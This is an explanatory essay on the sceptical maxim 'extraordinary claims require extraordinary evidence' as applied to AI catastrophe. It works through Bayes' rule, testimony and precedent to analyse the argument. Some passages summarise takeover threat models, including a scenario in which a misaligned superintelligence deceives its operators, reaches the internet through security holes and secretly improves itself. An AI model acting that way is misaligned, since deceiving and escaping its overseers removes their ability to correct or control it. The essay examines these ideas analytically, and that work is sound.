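# "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" and claims of AI catastrophe

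## Where the maxim comes from and how it is used against claims of AI catastrophe

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a maxim of scientific scepticism that the American astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in the late 1970s. It means that the less likely a claim looks at the outset, the more evidence a careful person should want before accepting it. Most people would take a neighbour's word that there is a fox in the garden, but they would want a photograph if she reported a tiger, even if they thought her just as honest. The two reports differ in prior probability, which is how likely a person judges a claim to be before considering a given body of evidence.

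Critics of warnings about artificial intelligence now use the maxim too. They apply it to the claim that advanced AI could cause an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. (Any other future counts as a benign outcome, whether AI stalls, stays under control or proves harmless.) The critics argue that this claim is extraordinary, that nobody has produced extraordinary evidence for it, and that those who make it must prove it before anyone else has to believe it or act on it. This argument conflates whether to believe the claim with whether to act on it, and the two questions need different arguments.

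### From Hume to Sagan

The idea is much older than Sagan's wording. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, collected versions of it going back to 1708. It grew out of arguments about miracles, the most influential of which is David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748). Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and argued that testimony loses force as the reported event becomes more unusual, because what people already know about the world counts against it. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, reads Hume as calling a claim extraordinary only when a massive body of observations directly contradicts it. Extraordinary evidence, on this reading, is a very large number of observations supporting the claim. A claim that is merely new, or that most people reject, does not qualify as extraordinary.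 Deming also complains that scientists invoke the maxim to shut out research into anomalies.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed the idea in numbers in the 1810s. If an urn holds one black ball and 999,999 white ones, drawing the black ball is extraordinary in Laplace's sense because it belongs to a class with very few members, and a report of it needs correspondingly strong proof. Deming objects that working scientists never know what is in the urn.

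The modern maxim came out of disputes over the paranormal. Marcello Truzzi, an American sociologist, wrote in a 1975 letter to the journal *Parapsychology Review* that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof", and he expanded on this in his own journal, *Zetetic Scholar*, in 1978. Truzzi considered a thing extraordinary if it was unexpected, and he conceded that what people expect depends on their experience and background. Sagan used the maxim in a newspaper interview in 1977, in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979), and in the television series *Cosmos* (1980), when discussing visits by extraterrestrials. He preferred "evidence" to "proof", and he never said what makes a claim or a piece of evidence extraordinary. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) concludes that the usual account, which traces the maxim from Hume and Laplace through Truzzi to Sagan,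 is roughly right but simplifies the details.

In *Broca's Brain*, the maxim comes at the end of a passage about a dispute within a committee. Some members wanted to combat every doctrine that seemed pseudoscientific, while others wanted to judge each issue on its merits, with the burden of proof falling "squarely on those who make the proposals". Burden of proof here means the duty to provide enough support for a claim, together with a rule for what happens if nobody does. In a criminal court, the prosecution has this duty, and the defendant is acquitted if it fails. Sagan sided with the second group and added that the extraordinary "should certainly be pursued".

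The committee was most likely the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal, which Truzzi helped to found in 1976 and to which Sagan belonged from the start, as Haught notes in an article on Sagan's scepticism. Truzzi left after about a year in a disagreement over whether to let believers in the paranormal take part, and that fits Sagan's description well. (A version of the passage that circulates online names the Federal Communications Commission instead, an American broadcasting regulator with no obvious stake in the matter.)

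So Sagan linked the maxim to the burden of proof early on. But his rule was to keep investigating an unproven claim without accepting it, and he was writing about levitation and astral projection, where waiting for better evidence does little harm. In a 1983 article on nuclear war, he also took into account the size of the possible loss.

### How strong the claims about AI are

The critics usually dispute the argument that developers will soon build superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people at nearly all mental work), that nobody will be able to control it, and that it will therefore endanger humanity. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, by David Shapiro (writing as daveshap), attributes roughly this argument to the "Doomers", as he calls them, and to a book he wrote before he broke with the AI safety movement.

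People who accept some version of the argument differ greatly in how confident they are. The most confident think catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds such systems. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes nearest to this view among the speakers studied in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, in a system that rewrites itself, with no second chance after a failure. This shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety. To conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, he must also assume that a system without such a guarantee will eventually fail beyond repair.

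A weaker claim is that catastrophe is likely, or more likely than not. Shapiro attacks this claim, worded as "AI will probably kill everyone".

The claim that the chance is too high to ignore is weaker still. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent thinks a benign outcome nineteen times as likely as a catastrophe, and may still find 5 per cent intolerable. Shapiro reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton holds a view close to this, that people who are sure of doom are crazy and so are people who are sure that all will be fine. Shapiro calls this "a much more reasonable take". So even an essay with the maxim for its title does not reject the weakest of the claims, which is a reason to be suspicious of any use of the maxim that doesn't specify its target. Evidence far too weak to make catastrophe likely may be enough to support a figure of 5 per cent, and a critic who rejects even that figure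 as too high must be more than 95 per cent confident of a benign outcome.

### Andreessen's unstated premise

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, used the maxim on the podcast of the interviewer Lex Fridman in 2023. The clearest account of how it works in his argument is a reconstruction by Koçak and colleagues, who wanted to identify the specific points on which people disagree about AI. They had language models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI in nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, and then break each summary into conclusions and their premises. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and decided between them. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that a speaker needed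 but had not stated, and marked these as implicit. Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 76 per cent rested on at least one implicit premise.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, drawn from thirty summaries, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation. But the models worded the premises, so what follows paraphrases Andreessen rather than quoting him.

Besides the maxim, Andreessen's chain contains two complaints about arguments for AI catastrophe: that they offer no testable hypothesis, and that they contradict themselves by imagining a machine clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly or malfunction because of a bug in its own code. The maxim appears as an explicit premise, which the models labelled a value judgement. It supports his conclusion only with the further premise that "AI will destroy humanity" is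 an extraordinary claim. Andreessen left that premise unstated, so the models filled it in and labelled it factual. Across the whole corpus, speakers stated about 91 per cent of their factual premises openly, but Andreessen presumably thought this one too obvious to need saying. He concludes that the arguments are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

Koçak and colleagues compared this chain with one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe and who had appeared on the same podcast. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent system with the wrong goals would deceive its operators, exploit security holes to reach the internet, and secretly improve itself until it could kill everyone. The models identified four points of conflict between the two men, including whether the claim is extraordinary but not the maxim itself. They classed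 the dispute over whether the claim is extraordinary as derivative, meaning that it would disappear if the two men could settle whether the escape story is coherent. That seems only half right. An incoherent story would fully justify Andreessen's scorn, but a coherent one may still be very improbable, and the two men would go on disagreeing about how improbable.

The study's wider results support the same conclusion. The models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, which in this study covers human extinction and loss of control, and classified 7,526 of the pairs as reaching incompatible conclusions. They then searched those pairs for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled every other point.

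| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the mix of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Causal beliefs and forecasts together make up about two thirds of the roots. In the most common pessimistic story, a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists answer that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI, because it is designed rather than evolved, lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. These are disputes about how machines will behave and how fast they will improve. Anyone who calls the pessimists' conclusion extraordinary takes a side in these disputes without arguing for it.

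These results call for caution because the speakers are all one interviewer's guests, and the doctoral students checked how well the models extracted arguments, not how well they compared them. Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for disputes over what counts as good grounds for belief. A dispute over the maxim would be one of those, so the study may undercount them. Pessimists may still feel the burden of proof. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones, and Koçak and colleagues wonder whether pessimists on the podcast felt compelled to argue at greater length.

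### Shapiro's charge that the evidence is missing

Shapiro focuses on the evidence for the claim, whereas Andreessen's argument depends on what kind of claim it is. Writing about two years after a March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, Shapiro was answering a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that superintelligent AI could take over by 2027. He says the forecast rests on three assumptions: that faster progress makes AI more dangerous, that giving AI acceptable goals is hard or impossible, and that people can predict the character of a technology that does not exist. The forecasters never state the first two, he says. He sees no support for any of the three, and says that when he pressed people in AI safety for data, theory or models, "they had nothing".

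He quickly qualifies this by granting that some safety papers show current systems behaving badly under certain conditions, but he sets these aside as artificial experiments. His complaint is therefore about the quality of the evidence, and it depends on how much people can learn about future systems from artificial experiments. He also argues that current AI accepts correction, that he found it easy in his own experiments to give AI whatever values he wanted, and that chatbots say they care about human life when asked. The last point is weak evidence, since a system trained to give agreeable answers would say this whether or not it cared.

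Shapiro remarks that the pause never happened and that "nothing bad happened either". Two uneventful years with the systems of 2023 to 2025 are weak evidence about superintelligence, because none of those systems was superintelligent. He also rejects a pause because he thinks geopolitics makes one impossible. That objection, if sound, would apply even if there were excellent evidence of danger.

### The argument in steps

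Neither man sets out the whole argument. In its fullest form it runs:

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe is an extraordinary claim.
3. The evidence offered for it is not extraordinary.
4. So we should not believe it.
5. The burden of proof lies on those who make the claim.
6. So nobody need do anything about it until they have met that burden.

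Andreessen's argument, as the models reconstructed it, ends at (4), which is about belief. Even that step is ambiguous, because "We should not believe it" may mean that we should think the claim false, or only that we should not treat it as established. Steps (1) to (3) support the second reading much better than the first, because a lack of strong evidence for a claim is not yet evidence against it.

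Step (6) is about action, and it does not follow from (4). Step (5) is meant to close the gap, but it can do so only if we add a rule that developers and governments carry on as before unless someone proves the danger. Criminal courts have a rule like this. They acquit when the prosecution fails to prove its case, without having to believe that the defendant is innocent, because most legal systems count convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. The rule in (6) would need a comparable reason, and the maxim doesn't provide one. A homeowner who doesn't believe her house will burn down this year may still insure it. Similarly, someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5 per cent can fully accept (4) and still reject (6).

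## How much evidence an improbable claim needs

The maxim, step (1) of the argument, doesn't specify how much evidence is needed, but a formula from probability theory called Bayes' rule can. Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher, presented the essay behind the formula to the Royal Society in December 1763, two years after its author, Thomas Bayes, died. Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, argues from new evidence about the title Price gave the essay that Price almost surely took up the work to counter Hume on a point of theology, and that Bayes may well have done so too. Sceptics now use the formula to justify the maxim, but Price probably wanted to use it against Hume's argument, the maxim's best-known forerunner.

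### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same thing as odds of 1 to 999: one chance that the claim is true against 999 that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A person's prior odds on a claim are her odds before she considers a piece of evidence, and her posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The posterior probability is the posterior odds converted to a probability. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

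Suppose a smoke alarm always sounds on a day when there is a fire, and also sounds on one fireless day in a hundred because of burnt toast. The alarm is 100 times as likely to sound on a day with a fire as on a day without one, so its likelihood ratio is 100. If fires break out on one day in 10,000, the alarm raises the probability of a fire to only about 1 per cent, but most people still check, which is sensible. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so it leaves the claim's probability unchanged, while a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

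Now take a claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. (Where a prior for AI catastrophe could come from is a separate and harder question.) A probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, so getting there from 1 to 999 takes a likelihood ratio of 999, or roughly 1,000. To reach 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, takes a ratio of 111. To reach 1 per cent takes only about 10. The same sum for other starting points gives these likelihood ratios:

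| Probability to reach | From 1 in 100 | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (no evidence needed) | 10 | 10,100 |
| 5% | 5 | 53 | 52,600 |
| 10% | 11 | 111 | 111,000 |
| 50% | 99 | 999 | 1,000,000 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 98,901 | 99,000,000 |

So the evidence needed depends on the strength of the claim as well as on the prior. From any of these starting points, the claim that catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance needs a ratio 19 times as high as the claim that it has a 5 per cent chance. A claim of near-certainty, say 99 per cent, needs a ratio nearly 1,900 times as high as the 5 per cent claim. Step (3), that the evidence is not extraordinary, may therefore be a good reply to only some of the people who worry about AI.

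The word "require" in the maxim obscures this by suggesting that evidence must pass a threshold. *When is evidence "sufficient"?* (Travis M., 2025) finds the same error in the popular advice to believe only what we have sufficient evidence for, which treats belief as all or nothing when it comes in degrees. Suppose someone gives a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50. She would still be about 95 per cent sure that the claim was false, but she would think it nearly fifty times as likely as before, and she might have good reason to behave differently.

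Enough evidence can overcome any prior except exactly zero, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. For this reason, the philosopher of science John Earman refuses in *Hume's Abject Failure* to give a zero prior even to alien abductions, although he doesn't believe any of the reports.

### Strong evidence need not be spectacular

If the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence, then "extraordinary evidence" can only mean evidence with a high ratio. Such evidence may be quite dull, like a dated till receipt that disproves an alibi. A blurred film of a flying saucer is spectacular, but hoaxers can make one easily, so such a film is not much more probable if saucers exist than if they don't.

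Deming also denies that extraordinary evidence is a separate type of evidence, but he measures its amount by counting observations. He argues that if people have watched a piece of lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations of lead hanging in the air to establish that it can. Counting is a poor substitute for the likelihood ratio. A hundred thousand people at a conjuring show may all see the lead float because of the same hidden wire, and one careful test that ruled out wires and magnets might be stronger evidence than all their reports.

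Counting observations can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Deming holds that old observations weigh against a claim only if they were made under exactly the conditions it describes, so ten million falling stones are no evidence that a machine with wings and an engine can't fly. He applies this to cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature. If an experimenter changes even one parameter and then detects heat, Deming thinks the earlier failures no longer count, which leaves one observation for the claim and none against it. But a faulty thermometer would also produce that reading, and a thousand failures with similar equipment are surely some reason to suspect the thermometer. He is right about aircraft because we understand why wings and engines make a difference.

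### The lottery objection

Price thought that ordinary reports refute Hume. In his reply of 1767, which Earman reprints, he imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon facts, such as a death by lightning or a birth of triplets. Each event is rarer than a mistake in the newspaper. If readers rejected all nine reports for that reason, Price pointed out, they would treat a paper that is right six times in nine as though it were never right. A lottery is a stronger example, because people believe the announced result even though the odds against any particular result are enormous.

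William Lane Craig, an American philosopher and defender of Christianity, raises the same objection to the modern maxim. In *#604 Do Extraordinary Events Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Craig (2018) describes hearing on the news that someone in South Carolina had won a lottery jackpot at odds of about 1 in 320 million. He believed it at once, based on an ordinary broadcast.

Although the broadcast is ordinary, its likelihood ratio is very high. Earman works through a version in which a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports the winning number. Suppose the lottery has 1,000 tickets and she says that number 79 has won. If 79 did win, the chance that she would say so is 0.9. If another number won, she would have to make a mistake (a chance of 0.1) and then pick 79 from the 999 wrong numbers, a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000. Dividing 0.9 by that combined chance gives a likelihood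 ratio of 8,991. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1, and we should be 90 per cent confident that 79 won. With a million tickets, the prior odds would be far lower, but the number of possible mistakes would grow to match, so the answer would still be 90 per cent.

Suppose the same witness instead reports the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones, again with one mistake in ten. She says "white". This time the only mistake she can make about a black ball is to call it white, so the chance that she does is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, and the probability that the ball really is white is 1 in 112. The prior and her error rate are the same as before, but the probability that her report is true has fallen from 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

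Price missed this difference. He believed that whatever an honest witness reports is as likely to be true as she is reliable, and he applied this rule to a report that the one black ball had been taken in the dark from a heap with 99 white ones. He put the probability that the report was true at 9 in 10, but the correct figure is 1 in 12.

He handled dishonesty much better. Suppose a group of friends have bet on a certain number. If a man who knows about the bet tells them that the number has won, they will doubt him, but they will believe a stranger who has never heard of the bet, because the stranger would have no reason to name that number unless it had won. Similarly, if Earman's witness has money on 79 and names it every time she misreports, her report becomes nearly useless, because its likelihood ratio falls from 8,991 to 9, as with the urn.

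The philosopher Peter Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, uses such cases to identify Hume's mistake. Hume compared the improbability of the event with the probability that the testimony is false in any way, when he should have used the probability of a false report of this particular event. Under Millican's corrected rule, testimony cannot make an improbable event more likely than not unless a false report of that event would be even less probable. The report of the winning ticket passes this test, because the chance of a mistaken "79" is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of the win is 1 in 1,000. The report of the white ball fails it by a wide margin.

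Hume's cruder comparison works where there is only one way to be wrong, as in a yes-or-no test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. Most people trust a positive result far too much because they forget how rare the condition is. Millican credits Hume with seeing that base rates, meaning how common a thing is to begin with, should affect what we believe. But Millican's repaired rule cannot dismiss a whole class of claims at once, because someone has to find out how often people falsely report that sort of thing.

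Craig accepts Bayes' rule and says that the dispute is about the word "extraordinary". He thinks the maxim is false if the word means enormous or unusual, and trivially true if it means only that the evidence favours the claim (a formulation he credits to his friend Lydia McGrew). He had earlier called the maxim "demonstrably false" without offering the second reading, in a passage quoted by Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 2* (2012), which defends the maxim on Bayesian grounds. He is right that the evidence need not be unusual. But he sets much too weak a standard when he concludes that it need only be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence twice as probable if the claim is true would raise the probability of the lottery win only from 1 in 320 million to 1 in 160 million. The ratio has to exceed 320 million to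 make the win more likely than not, and the broadcast meets that requirement because a careless newsroom could have named any of millions of other people by mistake. Even if the maxim is trivially true, people often get it wrong, as the readers of genetic tests show.

None of this gives much support to predictions of AI catastrophe. A lottery report is strong evidence because somebody watched the draw and would have announced a different number if another had come up. Nobody has yet observed whether AI will cause a catastrophe. An expert's warning is evidence only to the extent that she would have been less likely to give it if AI were going to be harmless.

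### How common strong evidence is

Even so, people encounter evidence every day that is strong enough to overcome a tiny prior. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu describes telling a stranger his name. The prior odds that a given person is called Mark Xu are at most about 1 to 1,000,000. Xu guesses that, after hearing his name, the stranger would happily have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said "Mark Xu". If both figures are right, his saying so had a likelihood ratio of 20 million. He concludes that extraordinary claims do require extraordinary evidence, but that such evidence may be more common than we think.

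In *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of the essay, someone asks the narrator whether he is evil, and he says no. His answer is weak evidence because evil people would also say no, and the parody puts the likelihood ratio below 2. The narrator and a man who introduces himself as Mark Xu are both talking about themselves, and both may be honest, but the introduction is much stronger evidence because almost nobody with a different name would make it.

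Readers of Xu's essay found other limits. Marcello Herreshoff argued that strong evidence is common when it makes an unlikely idea worth serious consideration, but much rarer when it turns a serious possibility into a near-certainty. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence, inspecting a licence could not make anyone more than 99.9 per cent sure of Xu's name. Another reader said he would be suspicious if the stranger introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore. This reader quoted the philosopher William MacAskill's comparison with a shuffled pack of cards. Any order of the cards has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, and we accept whichever one we see. But if the pack comes out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it, because that would explain the order much better.

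Herreshoff's point applies to claims about AI. A good argument that nobody had considered before might quickly raise the probability of catastrophe from negligible to a few per cent. Raising it from there to 99 per cent would take evidence that ruled out nearly every other outcome, and a better version of the same argument wouldn't do that.

### Independent and dependent evidence

Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case. Their likelihood ratios multiply if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one piece doesn't change how likely the others are. If the claim again starts at 1 in 1,000, three independent reports with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, which raises the claim's probability to about 50 per cent.

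If the second and third reports copy the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so each has a ratio of 1. The total stays at 10 and the probability at about 1 per cent. Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the three reporters worked separately but relied largely on the same source, so that each later report is only 1.5 times as probable if the claim is true, given what the earlier ones said. The total is then 10 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 22.5, and the probability is just over 2 per cent. Three similar-looking reports can therefore raise the probability to anywhere between about 1 and 50 per cent, depending on how independent they are.

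In 1838 the English mathematician Charles Babbage argued against Hume that some number of independent and generally truthful witnesses would be enough to establish a miracle, however improbable. Earman shows that the witnesses need only be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't, even if they aren't generally truthful. If 90 per cent of witnesses would report a real miracle and 60 per cent would report one that never took place, each report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Yet eighteen such reports, if independent, would raise the probability of a claim from 1 in 1,000 to better than even.

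Earman then has to explain why he still rejects alien abductions, which have plenty of witnesses. He says a very low prior is not enough to explain it, because even hundreds of millions of witnesses would fail to convince him, though pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. His main reason is that the witnesses are not independent. They draw similar creatures and tell similar stories, which he attributes to their having seen the same television programmes.

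Anyone who counts experts or arguments on either side of the AI debate has to make the same allowance. If a hundred researchers fear catastrophe because they all read and accepted one argument, most of the evidence is in that argument, and the hundredth researcher's agreement adds little. A hundred researchers who dismiss the danger because each has heard that the others do provide no better evidence.

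### Does the maxim hold back new ideas?

Some critics think the maxim does harm even if the mathematics is sound. The philosopher Theodore Schick argued that an extraordinary claim needs no extraordinary evidence if it provides the most adequate explanation of what we observe. In many cases this test agrees with Bayes' rule, because if every ordinary explanation makes the evidence very improbable and the extraordinary one makes it probable, the likelihood ratio is already high. Where the two disagree, Schick's test is less safe. A tiger would explain an overturned dustbin as well as a fox would, but a fox is more likely because foxes are more common. The best available explanation may also be a bad one if nobody has thought of the true one yet.

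The psychologist Etzel Cardeña has pointed out that scientists at first considered many revolutionary discoveries extraordinary, and that these might never have won wide acceptance if everyone had insisted on extraordinary evidence. Deming gives a more recent case, a 2007 proposal by a group of geologists that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. They had found glass and carbon spherules, raised levels of iridium and traces of widespread fires in sediments of the right age. Two critics invoked the maxim and warned that serious attention to "spectacular stories" would use up science's public credibility. Deming adds that the established results the maxim protects may also be unreliable. In a *Nature* survey, 52 per cent of researchers agreed that science has a significant crisis of reproducibility.

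Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a mathematical psychologist, replies that extraordinary claims are often false and that publishing them "pollutes the literature". A simple calculation supports him. Suppose one in 1,000 claims is true, and researchers test them all with an experiment that never misses a true claim and wrongly confirms a false one 5 per cent of the time, a common standard in science. They will confirm about fifty false claims for each true one. Cardeña's argument also relies on strange ideas that turned out to be right, which historians remember while forgetting most of the others.

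But although a low prior is a reason to withhold belief from a single positive result, it isn't by itself a reason to leave a claim untested or to keep the result from people who might want to repeat the experiment. Richard Shiffrin, another psychologist, would use the maxim to judge which explanation is best, not to decide what gets published. Suyog Chandramouli has suggested printing the reviewers' views of a claim's plausibility beside it. Either approach would address much of Wagenmakers's concern.

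### What is left of the maxim

Bayes' rule supports the maxim, but the same multiplication applies to every claim, whether it is about the fox or the tiger, and to the claim's denial. The likelihood ratio needed rises steadily as the prior falls. There is no threshold above which a different standard of evidence applies, though we notice the requirement only when it is hard to meet.

The prior also enters the calculation only once. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a very low prior because it sounds incredible cannot then discount each piece of evidence for the same reason. As Price saw, the strangeness of a story can separately make a report less reliable if it tempts people to lie or exaggerate, but the critic has to show that it did so in this case.

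The maxim doesn't set how much evidence a claim needs until someone supplies a prior probability. Suppose two people agree on everything about the evidence for a claim, including that its likelihood ratio is 100. If one started at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 100,000, the first now thinks the claim about 92 per cent likely and the second puts it at 0.1 per cent. Both have followed the maxim correctly, and neither can use it to show that the other's prior was wrong.

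## What makes a claim extraordinary: low probability, lack of precedent or conflict with intuition

Step (2) of the argument is that AI catastrophe is an extraordinary claim, and "extraordinary" can mean at least three things. The claim may be improbable (its prior probability is low), unprecedented (nothing like what it describes has ever happened) or incredible (it strikes most people as absurd). The claims Sagan had in mind, such as levitation, were extraordinary in all three senses, so he had little need to say which he meant.

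Critics who call AI catastrophe an extraordinary claim need to say whether they mean that it is improbable or that it is unprecedented. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Unlikely" is a judgement of probability, while "speculative" means that the claim goes beyond anything people have observed, and such a claim may be quite likely. Mitchell's stated reason was that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Without that reason, she would have shown only that the claim is new.

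### Cases that separate the three meanings

The result of a lottery draw is improbable, but it is neither unprecedented nor incredible, since somebody wins most weeks.

The first man-made nuclear chain reaction had no precedent. Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of graphite and uranium. But physicists had known since 1939 that a uranium nucleus releases several neutrons when it splits, and that these can split further nuclei. By measuring the neutrons as the pile grew, the team predicted roughly how many layers it would need to sustain a reaction. The prior probability of success was therefore high on the morning of the experiment.

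Nine years earlier, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". So the same event was incredible to an expert in 1933 and probable by 1942, and it was unprecedented throughout. (Or so everyone thought. In 1972, French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago. An event can lack a known precedent and still have one.)

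Meteorites are the opposite case. Country people had reported stones falling from the sky for centuries, but many educated Europeans of the eighteenth century thought the idea ridiculous. When villagers at Lucé in France saw a stone fall in 1768, a committee of the French Academy of Sciences that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier examined it and decided it was an ordinary stone struck by lightning. Opinion changed only after thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy in 1803 and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there to collect specimens and testimony. In 1808 Thomas Jefferson, still cautious about meteorites, expressed essentially the same idea as the maxim when he wrote that reports with no analogy to the known laws of nature needed "proofs proportioned to their difficulty".

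Jefferson's rule was sound, and Biot's investigation had produced the kind of evidence it required. The academicians wrongly discounted good testimony because they thought poorly of the witnesses. There were many earlier cases of falling stones, but educated people had explained them away.

A claim can be certain and still seem incredible. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even. Most people find this hard to believe at first, but it follows from simple arithmetic.

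### Which meaning the maxim needs

Bayes' rule uses a claim's prior probability and has no separate term for how novel or surprising the claim is. Step (1) of the argument is therefore true if "extraordinary" means improbable, but false if it means unprecedented or counterintuitive. People didn't need extraordinary evidence to expect Fermi's pile to work, even though it was unprecedented, or to accept the counterintuitive result of the birthday calculation.

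A critic has to use "extraordinary" in the same sense in steps (1) and (2). If she points out that AI has never killed everyone, or that the idea sounds like a film plot, she still has to show that these facts make the claim improbable, which they sometimes do.

Lack of precedent is a good sign of improbability when there have been many comparable trials. Laplace used the rule of succession to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. By the same rule, if an event has not happened in any of *n* trials, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). That chance is 20 per cent after three trials, 1 per cent after 98, and about 0.01 per cent after 10,000.

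Laplace's rule works only if the trials resemble one another. A woman of ninety-five has survived about 34,700 nights, so the rule puts her chance of dying tonight at about 1 in 34,700. Her real risk is more than twenty times as high, because she was much younger on most of those nights. Similarly, if a developer has released a series of increasingly capable AI systems without disaster, those releases are some evidence that the next system will be safe, but weaker evidence than the same number of releases of one unchanged system would be.

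Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, applies similar reasoning to the arrival of AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. People sometimes ask him why such AI should come soon when researchers have failed to build it for decades. He replies that thousands of years of failure would be a strong reason for doubt, but the effort began only in about 1956. The next few decades may therefore contain a large fraction of all the work ever done on the problem, and the failures so far are weak evidence that such AI won't come soon.

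That reply concerns whether powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will do harm. For the behaviour of superintelligent systems, the number of trials is probably zero. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 5.9 per cent of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 thought that superintelligence already existed. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half. Nobody should take that as the probability of catastrophe, since the rule would give the same answer for any other first result of building a superintelligent system, so the lack of trials supports neither pessimists nor optimists.

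A critic may answer that humanity has survived many other dangerous inventions, from gunpowder to nuclear weapons. This answer assumes that those inventions belong in the same reference class as AI, meaning the set of past cases people use to estimate the risk of a new one, and that assumption needs its own argument.

### Why nobody can remember an extinction

The argument from precedent has a further difficulty when the event is human extinction, because no living person could find a past extinction of their own species, however dangerous its history was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), examined how this distorts estimates of how often natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions happen. Scientists make these estimates by counting past disasters in the geological record, so they will underestimate the frequency of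 any kind that tends to wipe out observers.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planets, each has one intelligent species and a 50 per cent chance of a giant eruption. One species in ten survives an eruption. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 species survive on the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 surviving species, or about 9 per cent, find an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50 per cent. If no species could survive an eruption, none would ever find one in its past, and scientists who relied on the record alone would put the chance at zero.

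The fact that humanity has never gone extinct is weak evidence that extinction is improbable, because anyone alive to check would find it true whether the past was safe or terribly dangerous. This selection effect is not evidence of danger either, so we can't conclude that extinction is likely just because we could never have observed one. We have to judge the probability of extinction from everything else we know.

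The effect also leaves much of the record intact. AI catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human control, which people could survive and notice, so the fact that no machine has yet taken control of the world counts as ordinary evidence. People would also remember any lesser disaster that came before a greater one, and palaeontologists can count the extinctions of other species.

Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their own survival as evidence. In an example by John Leslie, a firing squad of many marksmen shoots at a prisoner, who finds himself alive. He could never have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's long survival is some evidence that extinction is rare.

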